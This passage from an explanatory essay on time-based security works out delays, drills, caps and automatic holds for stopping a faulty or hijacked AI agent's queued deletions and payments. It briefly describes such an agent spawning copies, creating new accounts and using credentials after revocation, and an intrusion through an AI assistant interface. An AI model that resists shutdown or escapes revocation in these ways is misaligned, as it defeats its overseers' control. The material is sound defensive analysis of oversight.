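Sometimes the attacker is a program that the company runs. Suppose the company's AI agent has queued a deletion that nobody asked for, either because of a fault or because an outsider has taken control of the agent. The staff have to cancel the deletion, shut down the agent, and revoke its credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access to other systems).

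The staff should cancel the pending deletion first, because shutting down the agent doesn't remove its requests from the queue, and the deletion will run on schedule even if the agent no longer exists. Next they need to stop the agent, along with any copies, scheduled jobs and other agents it has started. If it can create accounts, they should withdraw that right before they close any. Otherwise they may face a new account for each one they close, as the staff in Eindhoven did.

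Credentials can take the longest to disable. Many services accept an access token, a temporary pass, until it expires, without checking with the issuing system that it is still valid. If the company blocks the agent's account at noon and its newest token has an hour left, anything that holds the token can keep using it until one o'clock. At one command every 1.4 seconds, that allows about 2,600 commands. Permanent keys are worse because they work until someone finds and deletes them. IntelFusions reports that CISA's red team found Amazon cloud keys that were not set to expire.

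With illustrative times, the reaction might look like this, counted from the moment someone gives the order:

| Step | Time needed | Finished at minute |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the pending deletion | 1 minute | 1 |
| Stop the agent and everything it has started | 5 minutes | 6 |
| Block its account and delete its permanent keys | 10 minutes | 16 |
| Wait for its last token to expire | 60 minutes | 76 |
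| Check that its old credentials no longer work | 10 minutes | 86 |

R is one minute for the deletion and 76 minutes for the agent as a whole, or 86 with the check. The company can accept the longer time if every harmful action the agent can request also goes through the queue, and someone keeps cancelling its requests until the last token has expired. If the agent can also send email or copy files without delay, it can keep doing so for the full 76 minutes.

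A timed test gives better evidence of reaction time than a survey of how fast managers believe they could stop an agent. A manager who has never stopped one may not know about a copy on a colleague's laptop or a key in an old script. To run the test, the company can set up a harmless agent with the same kinds of access as the real one, order its shutdown, and keep trying its credentials until every service refuses them.

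### Drills

A tester can measure R as a whole by putting a harmless request that looks malicious into the queue without warning the people who should react. Someone senior has to know about the test, so that nobody calls the police or shuts down the company. The tester notes the time when the reviewer recognises the request and when each of the five steps ends.

Timing each step separately shows where the delay is. If a drill takes three hours and the team spends two and a half of them finding a manager, a faster cancellation button won't help much. Automatic reactions can avoid waiting for people, but they have drawbacks too.

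The time of a drill matters as much as the method. Drills on Tuesday mornings measure R at its shortest, so some should take place at random hours and others at hours an attacker would choose, such as just after five on a Friday or the evening before a holiday.

The slowest results matter most, and they are also the easiest to explain away. Suppose nine drills take between 18 and 41 minutes, and in the tenth nobody reacts for 61 hours because the person on call has changed phones. The median is about half an hour and the mean is about six and a half hours, though no drill took close to six and a half hours. The tenth drill should be kept even though the phone problem was unusual and has since been fixed, because the next failure will probably be unusual too. If nobody ever reacts, the drill has no reaction time and should stay in the record as a failure. In the CISA test, for example, one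 organisation isolated machines within minutes and the other never reacted.

Ten drills without a late response are weak evidence that a team is reliably on time. A team that is late one time in ten still has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of being on time in all ten. To be 95 per cent confident that a team is late less than 1 per cent of the time, a company would need 299 drills with none late. That many full drills is impractical, but the company can test the quick steps much more often. Paging the person on call at a random hour and timing the answer takes a minute, and it would reveal, for example, that the page was going to a phone the person no longer used.

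A drill result also goes out of date. At DIVD, 40 volunteers left in 2025 and 49 joined. After a year like that, a call list from January could include dozens of people who have left and omit dozens who have joined. The company should repeat the drill when the call list changes, when it replaces the queue or the login system, and when it gives an agent new access.

Even repeated drills usually miss the effect of an intruder interfering with the defenders' tools or listening in, because testers tend to leave those tools alone. At the organisation where nobody responded, CISA's red team read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed. An attacker who can do that knows when the defenders are about to act, and can hurry. The staff therefore need a way to reach each other that doesn't depend on the network under attack, and some of the drills should use it.

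The decision is the hardest step to test, because it has no real consequences in a drill. A manager who orders a pretend shutdown in two minutes may hesitate for two hours when a real one would stop the company's sales. Past false alarms that staff took for real attacks are a better guide to how long this step takes, because whoever had to decide believed the attack and the consequences were real.

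## Setting the length of a delay on an automated action

Drills produce a different time on each occasion, but an imposed delay needs one definite length. The designer can get it in eight steps:

1. Fix the moment of harm, after which a cancellation no longer works.
2. Start the clock when reviewers can first see the pending action.
3. Estimate detection time (D) and reaction time (R) as distributions, each with a spread as well as an average.
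4. Choose an acceptable failure rate, meaning the share of recognised attacks that the defenders may stop too late.
5. Make the delay long enough that D + R exceeds it only that often.
6. Add time for absences.
7. Test the delay.
8. Measure D and R again when anything that affects them changes.

This example uses a payment queue with illustrative figures. An AI agent at a company requests large payments, and the system sends each one after a delay unless a person cancels it. When a payment is harmful, the detection time D averages 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the reaction time R averages 120 minutes with a standard deviation of 40. Both times are normally distributed and independent, so a slow detection doesn't make a slow reaction more likely.

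### Where the delay starts and ends

The delay has to end at the last moment when a cancellation still works, which may come before the money moves. Suppose the system collects payments in a file, closes the file, and sends it to the bank 15 minutes later. A reviewer who tries to cancel during those 15 minutes is too late, even though the company still has the money. (A bank can sometimes recall a payment it has already sent, but only if the thief has left the money where it arrived, so the designer should not count on it.)

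Detection time starts when the reviewers can first see the payment. The designer can ignore any time before that, as long as the system also starts its countdown then. If the countdown starts at the request instead, it keeps running while the reviewers' screen is down, so a two-hour fault uses up two hours of protection. It is safer to start the countdown when the review system confirms that it has received the payment, and to pause it whenever that system stops responding.

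### From averages to a quantile

The averages of D and R add up to 150 minutes. The normal distribution is symmetrical, so D + R exceeds 150 minutes half the time. With a 150-minute delay, the reviewers would recognise a harmful payment and start to react, but still lose the money half the time.

The designer therefore needs a quantile. The 99 per cent quantile of D + R is the time within which the defenders finish in 99 cases out of 100. The sum works as in EASI:

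Average of D + R = 30 + 120 = 150 minutes

Standard deviation of D + R = √(10² + 40²) = 41.2 minutes

Delay = 150 + z × 41.2

Here z is how many standard deviations above the average the delay has to be, and any table of the normal distribution lists it. For 99 per cent it is 2.326, which gives a delay of 246 minutes, or just over four hours. Other failure rates give these delays:

| Recognised attacks stopped too late | Delay |
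|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 150 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 203 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 218 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 246 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 277 minutes |

Small mistakes about when the delay ends matter more at this level than near the average. If the designer sets a delay of 246 minutes but overlooks the file that closes 15 minutes early, the reviewers have 231 minutes, and the failure rate rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent.

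A common shortcut is to add the 99 per cent quantiles of the two times. That gives 53 + 213 = 266 minutes, which errs on the safe side by 20 minutes because an attack that is unusually slow to detect is seldom also unusually slow to stop.

Bennett and Sasser advise changing the inputs one at a time to see how much each affects the result. For the payment queue, a detector that recognised every harmful payment instantly would shorten the necessary delay by 33 minutes, to 213. The company would gain more by making slow reactions rarer. Halving the standard deviation of R, from 40 minutes to 20, would shorten the delay by 44 minutes, to 202, even with the same average reaction time.

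### Long tails and bad days

Bennett and Sasser also warn that a simple method leaves the user responsible for making the inputs match real conditions. The normal distribution is convenient, but it makes very slow reactions much rarer than they are in most organisations. Each of the following changes to the example makes the 99 per cent quantile longer:

| Assumption about D and R | Delay needed for 99 per cent |
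|---|---|
| Normal and independent | 246 minutes |
| Normal, with a correlation of 0.5 | 257 minutes |
| Normal and perfectly correlated | 266 minutes |
| Lognormal (long-tailed) and independent | 274 minutes |
| Normal and independent, but estimated from only 20 drills | 286 minutes |
| Normal and independent, except that 2 per cent of reactions take eight hours longer | 630 minutes |

Detection and reaction times are likely to be correlated. A well-disguised payment takes longer to recognise, and a manager also hesitates longer before cancelling it because the invoice may be genuine. A second emergency on the same day slows both detection and reaction. SANS asks security teams whether they have rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week. The designer can avoid estimating the correlation by recording the total time from visible payment to successful cancellation in every drill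 and using those totals to set the delay.

The lognormal row uses the same averages and standard deviations as before. If the times are lognormal and the company keeps its 246-minute delay, it will be too late in 2.6 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

The last row of the table covers a different problem, in which the on-call phone fails to ring in one case out of 50 and nobody notices for eight hours. The average of D + R rises by less than ten minutes, to 160 minutes, and the 95 per cent quantile rises by about nine minutes. But the 99 per cent quantile now falls among the failed calls, and the necessary delay more than doubles. A team that ran 20 drills would have a 67 per cent chance (0.98²⁰) of never seeing the problem.

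A small number of drills makes the delay hard to estimate even when the times are normally distributed. The longest of 20 drills has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of being shorter than the true 99 per cent quantile, so the designer has to estimate the quantile by extending a fitted curve beyond the results. The curve's average and standard deviation are also uncertain, and statisticians have calculated larger values of z to allow for this. To be 95 per cent confident of covering 99 per cent of cases, the designer replaces 2.326 with 3.981 after 10 drills, 3.295 after 20 and 2.684 after 100, which gives delays of 314, 286 and 261 minutes respectively.

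A designer who trusts the average and the standard deviation but doesn't know the shape of the distribution can use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its average. It gives a delay of 560 minutes, more than twice the original. The whole difference comes from not knowing how slow the slowest cases are.

### Payments that nobody recognises

All of these delays apply only to harmful payments that the reviewers eventually recognise. If p is the share they recognise and F(T) is the share of D + R times no longer than the delay T, then:

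Share of harmful payments stopped = p × F(T)

With p at 90 per cent, the 246-minute delay stops 0.9 × 0.99 = 89.1 per cent of harmful payments. Lengthening it to 277 minutes would raise this to 89.9 per cent. A delay of a month or a year would stop 90 per cent.

The designer should therefore divide the target by p before looking up the quantile. A company that wants to stop 85 per cent of harmful payments needs 0.85 ÷ 0.9 = 94.4 per cent of its recognised cases to be in time, which requires a delay of 216 minutes. If it wants to stop 95 per cent, the division gives 106 per cent, so no delay is long enough and the company would have to improve recognition first. Raising p from 90 to 95 per cent while keeping the 246-minute delay would stop 94 per cent, which no delay could achieve at the original p.

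The estimate of p is usually rough. If reviewers recognise 90 out of 100 test payments, the true share could easily be between about 82 and 95 per cent, even if real attackers behave just like the testers. That uncertainty is far larger than the 0.8 percentage points the company would gain from the extra half hour.

An attacker can also try more than once. If five harmful payments are in the queue and the reviewers treat each one separately, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.891⁵, or 44 per cent. An easy remedy is that when reviewers recognise one harmful payment, they hold everything else the same agent has requested until someone has checked it. The attacker then has to get all five past the reviewers, at least if the payments arrive together.

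### Absences

The 246 minutes assume that someone is on duty. With nine-to-five staff, the delay for a payment requested at 5 p.m. on Friday also has to cover the 64-hour weekend gap:

64 hours + 4.1 hours = 68.1 hours

Payments requested earlier on Friday afternoon need the same delay. If one appears at 3 p.m., the staff have two hours to work on it before five, and they finish on Monday if they need longer. A delay of only 20 hours would be enough for an ordinary weeknight, but the Christmas weekend of 2026, with its 88-hour gap, would need 92.

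Short absences matter too when the delay is only four hours. Farhang and Grossklags mention that the Swiss Air Force's office hours also excluded lunch breaks. A company whose reviewers all take lunch at the same time has to add an hour to the delay. But if its drills included payments that arrived at lunchtime, the measured times already contain some of that hour, and adding all of it would count that part twice. The simplest way to avoid this is to measure D and R during staffed hours and then add the longest gap in staffing.

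Delaying every payment by 68 hours is expensive, so the company should compare that cost with the cost of paying people to be available. Suppose the agent requests 20 large payments a week, spread evenly over office hours, and each hour of delay costs $5 per payment in late fees and lost discounts. Having someone on call at home costs $20 an hour for the 128 hours a week outside office hours. Daytime shifts on Saturday and Sunday cost $40 an hour for a total of 16 hours.

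| Arrangement | Wait per payment | Weekly cost of waiting | Weekly cost of staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay, no extra cover | 68.1 hours | $6,810 | $0 | $6,810 |
| Someone on call every night and weekend | 4.1 hours | $410 | $2,560 | $2,970 |
| Weekend day shift | 20.1 hours | $2,010 | $640 | $2,650 |
| Delay that runs only in staffed hours | 17.2 hours on average | $1,720 | $0 | $1,720 |

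On-call cover shortens the wait by 64 hours, which saves $320 per payment, so it covers its cost at eight or more payments a week. But the 4.1-hour figure holds only if a person woken at three in the morning works as fast as one at a desk, which only night drills could confirm.

The cheapest arrangement, which needs no extra staff, is to count the 246 minutes only while reviewers are on duty. A payment requested at 10 a.m. on Tuesday goes out at 2:06 p.m. the same day, while one requested at 5 p.m. on Friday goes out at 1:06 p.m. on Monday. Payments wait longer only when part of the delay would otherwise pass with no reviewer on duty. The company has to keep the system's calendar accurate, because the delay would keep running through a public holiday that someone forgot to enter. A reviewer also has to come in if a payment must go out on a Saturday.

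### Testing and measuring again

A test of the finished delay should use the real queue and a harmless payment between two of the company's own accounts. In some tests, nobody cancels, and the tester checks that the payment waits the full 246 minutes. In others, a reviewer cancels in the last minute, because a cancellation that works at minute 10 may fail at minute 245 if the file has already closed.

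Unannounced drills then check whether people are fast enough. It takes far fewer drills to show that a delay is too short than to confirm that it is long enough. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, the chance of three or more late results in 50 drills is only 1.4 per cent, so a company that sees three should lengthen the delay at once. If it sees none, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

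A company needs to measure D and R again when its staff, tools or number of payments changes, since more payments can create a backlog. Adopting AI tools can change these times considerably. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's platform for sharing AI models. A system that uses language models to sort security signals flagged the intrusion. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. A company that adopted such tools but kept its old estimates might delay every payment longer than necessary.

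The same tools can fail in the middle of an attack. SANS, drawing on a July 2026 intrusion by an autonomous agent, warns that the safety controls of commercial AI models may refuse to process material from the attack, and that arranging a replacement takes weeks. Suppose an AI reviewer cuts the average D in the payment example from 30 minutes to 10 when it works. In one case out of 20 it refuses, and staff who are out of practice need 180 minutes to check the payment by hand. The average of D + R falls from 150 minutes to 138.5, but the 99 per cent quantile rises from 246 minutes to about 335, if the spread is otherwise unchanged. The company therefore needs a longer delay even though it is faster on average, unless it keeps a second tool ready or has its staff practise without the first.

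### The Dutch institute as a check

A designer can check the calculated delay against a real incident. The break-in at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure reportedly took about 28 hours to contain. A 48-hour delay would have left about 20 hours to spare, but a 24-hour delay would have been too short, and the 4.1 hours calculated for the payment queue would have been far too short.

The comparison mainly shows the risk of using optimistic inputs. Tim Burke, the consultant Muncaster interviewed, recommends that companies spend the first hour of an incident on containment. A designer who estimated R from this advice would have allowed one hour for work that reportedly took the institute at least nine.

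One incident that took 28 hours does not show that 48 hours is enough. A second incident from the same distribution of times would have an even chance of taking longer than 28 hours, whatever the distribution. Even if 48 hours were too short for 95 per cent of incidents, one in 20 would still end within that time. The times for the first incident may also change, since DIVD CSIRT lists the case as open.

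Another incident from the same autumn would have given the opposite answer. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that an intruder spent eight days in the systems of the hosting company Mittwald before anyone noticed, and compromised 56 customer projects. He got in through a server that lets customers connect AI assistants to their accounts, and he disguised his attempts. A 48-hour delay that started with the break-in would have expired six days before detection. (Mittwald believes that he used AI because only seconds passed between some of his steps, but an ordinary script could have been as quick.)

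Neither organisation was watching a queue of pending actions, and cancelling a payment is much easier than removing an intruder from a network. The 28 hours and the eight days are therefore poor estimates of D + R for the payment queue on a normal day. They are more relevant when the harmful payment is part of a larger break-in and the reviewers' own computers are under attack.

### When another hour stops paying

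The failure rate of 1 per cent was a choice. A company that can put a price on waiting and on losses can calculate the delay instead. Let c be the cost of one hour's delay for one payment, q the probability that a payment is harmful, and L the loss if a harmful payment goes through. The expected cost per payment is then:

Cost = c × T + q × L × (1 − p × F(T))

The company pays for the waiting on every payment, but it avoids a loss only on the few that are harmful, recognised and cancelled in time. Let f be the density of D + R, which measures how many cases finish per hour at each point of the distribution. Lengthening the delay by a few minutes costs c for each hour added and saves q × L × p × f(T) for each hour added. Extra delay stops paying where the two are equal:

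c = q × L × p × f(T)

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is harmful, or about one a year at 20 payments a week, and each harmful payment loses $200,000. If p is 0.9 and waiting costs $5 an hour, the density has to fall to 5 ÷ 180 = 0.028 per hour, which it does at 252 minutes. This is close to the 246 minutes from the 1 per cent rule. The expected cost is about $42 per payment, half from waiting and half from harmful payments that still get through, compared with $200 without any delay.

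The condition also holds at 48 minutes, where the density is still rising towards its peak. That is the worst delay in the neighbourhood. It costs $4 in waiting and stops hardly anything, so the total is $203, more than with no delay at all. The designer has to take the solution on the falling side of f, beyond the peak, and then compare it with having no delay:

| Share of payments that are harmful | Best delay on the falling side | Cost per payment with it | Cost per payment with no delay |
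|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 285 minutes | $225 | $2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 252 minutes | $42 | $200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 minutes | $21 | $20 |

A hundredfold change in q changes the best delay by less than an hour and a half. q matters much more for deciding whether to have a delay at all. When one payment in 10,000 is harmful, the delay costs slightly more than it saves.

A fixed delay of 68 hours to cover the weekend costs $340 per payment in waiting alone, so in this example the company would lose less money by sending every payment immediately. Any of the other three arrangements in the staffing table would be better than no delay.

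The cost condition and a fixed failure rate can lead to different delays. When one call in 50 failed, stopping 99 per cent of recognised attacks in time required a delay of 630 minutes. Lengthening the delay from 252 minutes to 630 would cost more than $31 per payment and prevent about $3 of expected loss. The company should repair the phone system, and until then it is better off accepting a failure rate of almost 3 per cent.

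### Which inputs are guesses

The cost of waiting (c) is the easiest to find because the company can look up its late fees and discounts, but it is rarely the same for every hour. For example, a payment due on Friday may cost nothing to delay until Friday afternoon but a lot to delay until Monday.

The loss (L) looks easy to estimate for a payment, since it is roughly the amount sent minus whatever the bank recovers. For other actions it can take almost any value. Of the 150 breaches with exact discovery times that Farhang and Grossklags studied, only 17 had any figures for the financial impact. The totals ranged from $100,000 to $133.3 million, and legal and regulatory costs were the largest category. The records were not always consistent. The case with the $100,000 total lists $137,000 in fraud losses, which should be included in that total.

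The share of harmful payments (q) is mostly guesswork because harmful payments are rare. If a company finds one among its last 1,000 payments, the true rate could be as low as 1 in 40,000 or as high as 1 in 180. The count also leaves out any harmful payments the company didn't notice. q may also change after the company introduces the delay, since some attackers will look for an easier victim and others will send more payments in the hope that one gets through.

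The density (f) is hard to estimate because the calculation uses its value in the tail, where there is almost no data. On the normal distribution, fewer than one drill in 100 would end between minute 246 and minute 276, so the value of f there depends almost entirely on the curve the designer chose to fit. With the lognormal distribution, the best delay would be 265 minutes instead of 252, a tolerable difference. Neither curve would account for a fault that nobody has yet seen in a drill, like the silent phone.

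## What to do when the rule cannot be met

Sometimes the longest delay a business can tolerate is shorter than D + R. Suppose waiting costs the company with the payment queue $50 an hour per payment instead of $5. The best fixed delay is then 200 minutes, which costs $207 per payment, counting both the waiting and the harmful payments that still get through. Sending every payment immediately costs $200.

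The company can still shorten D and R, lengthen P for the riskiest payments only, or stop letting the AI agent send payments by itself. With the other figures unchanged, these remedies compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Cost per payment |
|---|---|
| Send every payment at once | $200 |
| Delay every payment by 200 minutes | $207 |
| Halve D and R, and delay every payment by 110 minutes | $120 |
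| Delay only payments to new recipients, by 246 minutes | $51 |
| Have a person approve each payment | $45, plus wages |

Halving D and R saves $80 per payment compared with having no delay. At 20 payments a week, faster reviewers save the company money if they cost less than $1,600 a week.

The fourth row assumes that 10 per cent of payments, and 95 per cent of harmful payments, go to new recipients. An attacker could avoid this delay by changing an existing supplier's bank details, so the system should treat a changed account number as a new recipient.

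Requiring approval adds little delay here because a harmless payment goes out as soon as someone has checked it, after 30 minutes on average, instead of waiting for a fixed period to end. It is also safer if the on-call phone doesn't ring, because the payment is held until someone approves it, whereas a delayed payment goes out anyway. But someone has to check every payment, which is feasible for 20 a week and not for 10,000 a day. A reviewer who approves nearly every payment may also stop reading the details.

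### Limiting the loss

The remaining remedy is to accept that the attacker will have some time and limit what he can do with it. The owner of Schwartau's jewellery shop can only estimate how much robbers will take during the exposure time (E, or D + R with no protection), but the designer of a payment system can set a limit:

Greatest loss = cap on loss per hour × E

Suppose an AI agent sends refunds to customers who expect their money at once. The company caps refunds at $10,000 an hour, and its exposure time is 4.1 hours, the 99 per cent figure from the payment queue. An attacker who takes over the agent can steal up to $41,000 in that time.

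Underestimating detection and reaction time does less harm with this kind of limit than with a delay. If a delay is ten minutes too short, the attacker gets the whole payment, but ten more minutes of exposure under the cap cost $1,667. Halving E reduces the loss as much as halving the cap, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper.

The possible loss depends on how the system counts an hour. The $41,000 figure is right if the allowance builds up evenly, at about $167 a minute, and the agent cannot save it up. If the system instead allows $10,000 in any 60 minutes, the attacker can take that much at the start and again after each hour, five times in 4.1 hours, for a total of $50,000. If the count resets at the start of each clock hour, he can start at 12:59 and use six hourly allowances, or $60,000, before the defenders stop him at 17:05.

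The cap, like the running total that catches split payments, has to cover every account and route the attacker might use. Otherwise, he can take far more than $41,000.

The defenders must also detect the attack eventually, because an undetected attacker can take $240,000 a day indefinitely. A second cap over a longer period limits this loss. If a manager must approve any refunds once the month's total reaches $100,000, an undetected attacker gets at most $100,000 a month unless he also deceives the manager.

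Money is easy to cap because every dollar counts the same. A cap of 1,000 deleted records an hour would let an attacker delete 4,100 records in 4.1 hours, and he would start with the most valuable ones. A cap is also useless when a single action, such as publishing a secret key, does all the harm. A dollar cap would not suit the large payments in the queue, because a legitimate payment of $200,000 would take 20 hours.

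### Holding first and deciding later

Most of D + R in the payment queue is time that people need. A two-stage reaction lets software act first. When a detector raises an alarm, the system puts the payment on hold within seconds, and a person then decides whether to cancel or release it. The rule applies once to each stage:

Initial delay > time for the detector to raise an alarm + time for the hold to take effect

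Length of the hold > time for a person to assess the alarm + time to react

If the detector takes five seconds and placing a hold takes two, an initial delay of one minute is more than enough. The hold must last the full 246 minutes, but only suspicious payments wait that long.

Suppose the detector flags 1 per cent of all payments, including 90 per cent of the harmful ones, and reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the harmful payments it flags. The two stages stop 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 80 per cent of harmful payments, compared with 89 per cent if every payment waited 246 minutes. If waiting costs $50 an hour, it now adds less than $3 per payment, and the total is about $42. At the original $5 an hour, the two arrangements cost almost the same, so the automatic hold is worthwhile mainly when waiting is expensive.

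The designer also has to decide whether the system releases a payment that nobody has reviewed by the end of the hold period. If it does, the hold period must allow for nights and weekends, like any other delay. If the payment stays on hold, an attacker gains nothing by acting on a Friday evening, but a customer may wait until Monday for a refund.

Management has to approve the automatic hold in advance, because software that has to wait for a manager's permission saves no time. Schwartau recommends the same advance approval for reactions by human administrators.

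Security companies now advertise automatic reaction at machine speed, but the figures are their own claims. *CrowdStrike's Fal.Con 2026* (Smith, 2026) reports the company's statement that its new models catch 52 per cent more real threats than general-purpose models and remediate 48 times faster. A designer can't use the speed ratio in the rule without knowing how long the general-purpose models take. If they take an hour, 48 times faster is 75 seconds, and if they take a day, it is half an hour. The detection figure implies that the general-purpose models caught at most about 66 per cent of the threats, since 1.52 times any higher share would exceed 100 per cent.

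Speeding up only the software's part of a reaction may also make little difference. If the software takes two minutes of a 120-minute reaction time, making it 48 times faster still leaves a reaction time of just over 118 minutes.

### When the hold does the harm

An automatic hold takes effect before anyone has assessed the alarm, so it will sometimes stop people who have done nothing wrong. If the hold lasts until a reviewer decides, a backlog of reviews keeps innocent customers from their money, whereas with a plain delay a backlog lets the attacker's payment through.

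This happened on a large scale at the American bank Wells Fargo. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, found that the bank had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter had flagged a deposit as possibly fraudulent. Customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for at least two weeks on average. The bank froze accounts this way from 2011 to October 2016, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2022).

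The bank had to pay a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. These sums do not measure the cost of the freezes alone, because the CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* (2022) shows that they also cover other offences, such as wrongly refusing changes to mortgages.

The CFPB's *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* describes a similar case, in which a faulty fraud filter kept people from their unemployment benefits during the pandemic. JD Supra's *CFPB Fines Large National Bank* reports that the regulator also alleged the bank had made it difficult for customers to unfreeze their accounts, and that the bank settled without admitting or denying the allegations. If the allegations are right, both the filter and the second stage failed. A wrongful hold is only a nuisance if a person lifts it within an hour, but after weeks it can leave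 someone unable to pay the rent.

Any designer can learn from the remedy the CFPB imposed on Wells Fargo. According to Klaros' *What We Can Learn from the CFPB’s Record $3.7 Billion Judgment*, the bank may no longer freeze an account when a narrower measure, such as a hold on a single item, is enough to prevent further fraud. Suppose a customer has $3,000 in her account and deposits a suspicious cheque for $400. A hold on the cheque keeps her from spending $400 that may not exist, while a freeze also blocks access to the $3,000 that is hers.

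Klaros also points out that every fraud rule produces some false alarms, and that the regulator has not said how many make a filter faulty. A company can at least record how many holds prove wrongful and how long each lasts, and treat that time as a drawback of the defence.

Attackers can cause wrongful holds on purpose. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the user names can lock out the staff. At a company with 200 employees, locking out everyone takes 1,000 attempts, or 40 minutes for an AI agent that issues 1,500 commands an hour. The attacker can stop the company working without getting in, and may lock out the people who would have reacted to his next attack.

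Narrow holds reduce the damage from false alarms, since each one then stops only one action. A limit on the number of automatic holds would not solve the problem, because the attacker could use them all up with false alarms and then send the payment he wanted. The reviewers also need a way to log in that outsiders can't lock. The best reaction for the first, automatic stage is one that is easy to undo, such as holding a payment, which takes one click to release, rather than wiping a server, which may take days to restore.

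### A game in which protection time drops out

When a company can't meet the rule, it has to decide whether to improve protection, detection or reaction time first. Farhang and Grossklags studied a version of this question using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker attacks a system once every tA units of time, and each attack takes p to succeed. The defender checks the system every tD. When a check follows a successful attack, the defender needs d to detect the attack and r to restore the system. Neither player knows exactly when the other will move.

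If the defender checks often, his share of the time in control of the system is:

Share = (tA − tD/2 − d − r) ÷ tA

For example, with an attack every 100 hours, a check every 10, two hours for detection and three for reaction:

(100 − 5 − 2 − 3) ÷ 100 = 0.90

The attacker is in control for ten hours out of every hundred. Protection time, p, does not appear in the formula, although with these figures the formula holds only if p is at most five hours. Raising p from one hour to five does not change the attacker's share of time in control. The attacker succeeds four hours later, but the check that finds him also comes four hours later on average, because the defender always waits half a checking interval after the attack has succeeded.

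More frequent checks would help, but they cost money. For a defender who checks often, the best interval is √(2 × tA × cost of a check), with the cost measured in hours of control. So the ten-hour interval is right if a check costs as much as losing the system for half an hour. Cutting an hour from detection or reaction time also gains twice as much as cutting an hour from the checking interval.

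The result reverses when checks are rare. If the time between checks is at least tA + p + d + r, the share becomes:

Share = (tA + 2p) ÷ (2 × tD)

Detection and reaction times no longer matter here, and only a longer protection time helps. With an attack every 20 hours, a check every 100 hours and a protection time of five hours, the defender is in control 15 per cent of the time. Doubling the protection time raises this to 20 per cent.

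Farhang and Grossklags also calculate an equilibrium, a pair of intervals that neither player would gain by changing. In their example, a check costs ten times as much as an attack, and at equilibrium the defender checks every 28.9 units of time while the attacker attacks every 14.9. Attacks are then just rare enough for the second formula to apply, and the defender has control for only 36 per cent of the time. Protection time therefore matters in the one equilibrium they work out, although a designer using only the first formula would conclude that it never does.

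Both formulas depend on the assumption that nobody can see an attack until it has succeeded. Detection time, counted from the start of the attack, is then p plus the wait for the next check plus d. This is always longer than the protection time, so the defender cannot satisfy P > D + R however large p is.

An imposed delay on a visible request gives defenders time to cancel it before it takes effect. Suppose each request waits in a queue for 20 hours, with the same check every ten hours, two hours for detection and three for reaction. A check finds the request within ten hours, and the defenders cancel it within 15. If they recognise every harmful request, the attacker is never in control, so his share falls from 10 per cent to nothing.

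### Longer barriers for a slow response

Some defenders can't react much faster because their responders are far away. For example, some makers of small nuclear reactors want to save money by relying on the local police instead of an armed response force on site. *U.S. Domestic Small Modular Reactor Security by Design* (Evans, Parks and colleagues, 2021), a study for Sandia, tests this on an imaginary plant with four reactors near Portland, Oregon, where the police need 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) to arrive.

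In the first design, attackers could reach and sabotage the reactor in 1,497 seconds. The sensors had a 99 per cent chance of detecting them on the way, but the chance of interruption was zero. Better sensors could not have helped much, so the designers lengthened the attackers' path in four rounds:

| Design | Reactor | Spent fuel pool | Backup batteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,497 s | 1,380 s | 744 s |
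| Extra walls and doors, smoke and slippery liquid, batteries moved to the basement | 1,212 s | 1,096 s | 860 s |
| Concrete blocks behind the roll-up doors, more double doors | 1,452 s | 1,335 s | 1,350 s |
| Smoke and slippery liquid in more places, radar outside the fence | 1,729 s | 1,612 s | 2,567 s |
| A wall around the reactors below ground | 2,345 s | 2,228 s | 2,567 s |

The first round of changes cut the time attackers needed to reach the reactor by almost five minutes. In the original design, they spent 480 seconds breaking through a wall to avoid the sensors on the doors. A new wall blocked that route, so they went through two roll-up doors that took only 60 seconds each. Only the last round made all three paths take long enough, and the chance of interruption rose to 100 per cent for each target.

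An operator sets off the smoke and the slippery liquid after confirming the alarm, to slow the attackers until the police arrive. In exercises, tasks took 1.66 times as long with smoke, 1.55 times as long with slippery liquid, and 2.54 times as long with both. At that rate, a door that normally takes 30 seconds to get through would take about 76. Smoke and slippery liquid can also hinder the police, so Evans and colleagues recommend considering a separate entrance for the police.

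Longer barriers also affected the plant's own staff. The designers had concentrated so much on security that the building had no second emergency exit. Adding one changed the routes attackers could take, so the designers had to revise the walls and doors again.

Arriving in time was not enough to win. The study simulated 100 attacks for each number of attackers, who now had to disable several systems to cause a release of radiation. If nobody stopped them, this would take them 117 minutes. Eight police officers responded, and the table gives the percentage of attacks that the defenders stopped:

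| Number of attackers | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrive after 30 minutes | 99 | 93 | 78 | 65 | 41 |
| Police arrive after 60 minutes | 96 | 95 | 85 | 67 | 59 |
| Police arrive after 30 minutes, two armed guards on site | 99 | 97 | 88 | 74 | 61 |

Against eight attackers, the police did better when they arrived half an hour later. Evans and colleagues explain that the attackers had spread out by then, some to break through doors and others to stand guard, so the eight officers could fight them two at a time. With 100 runs each, the gap between 41 and 59 is probably not chance, though the smaller gaps may be. P > D + R holds for both arrival times, since 117 minutes is longer than either, but the rule cannot be used to predict who wins the fight.

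The study also warns that 30 minutes may be too short an estimate for most sites, and that attackers could block the road. After the fourth round, the path to the spent fuel pool left only seven minutes to spare, even if the alarm sounded at the start. The changes made with the second emergency exit raised the margin to about 54 minutes.

### Whether any gap is left

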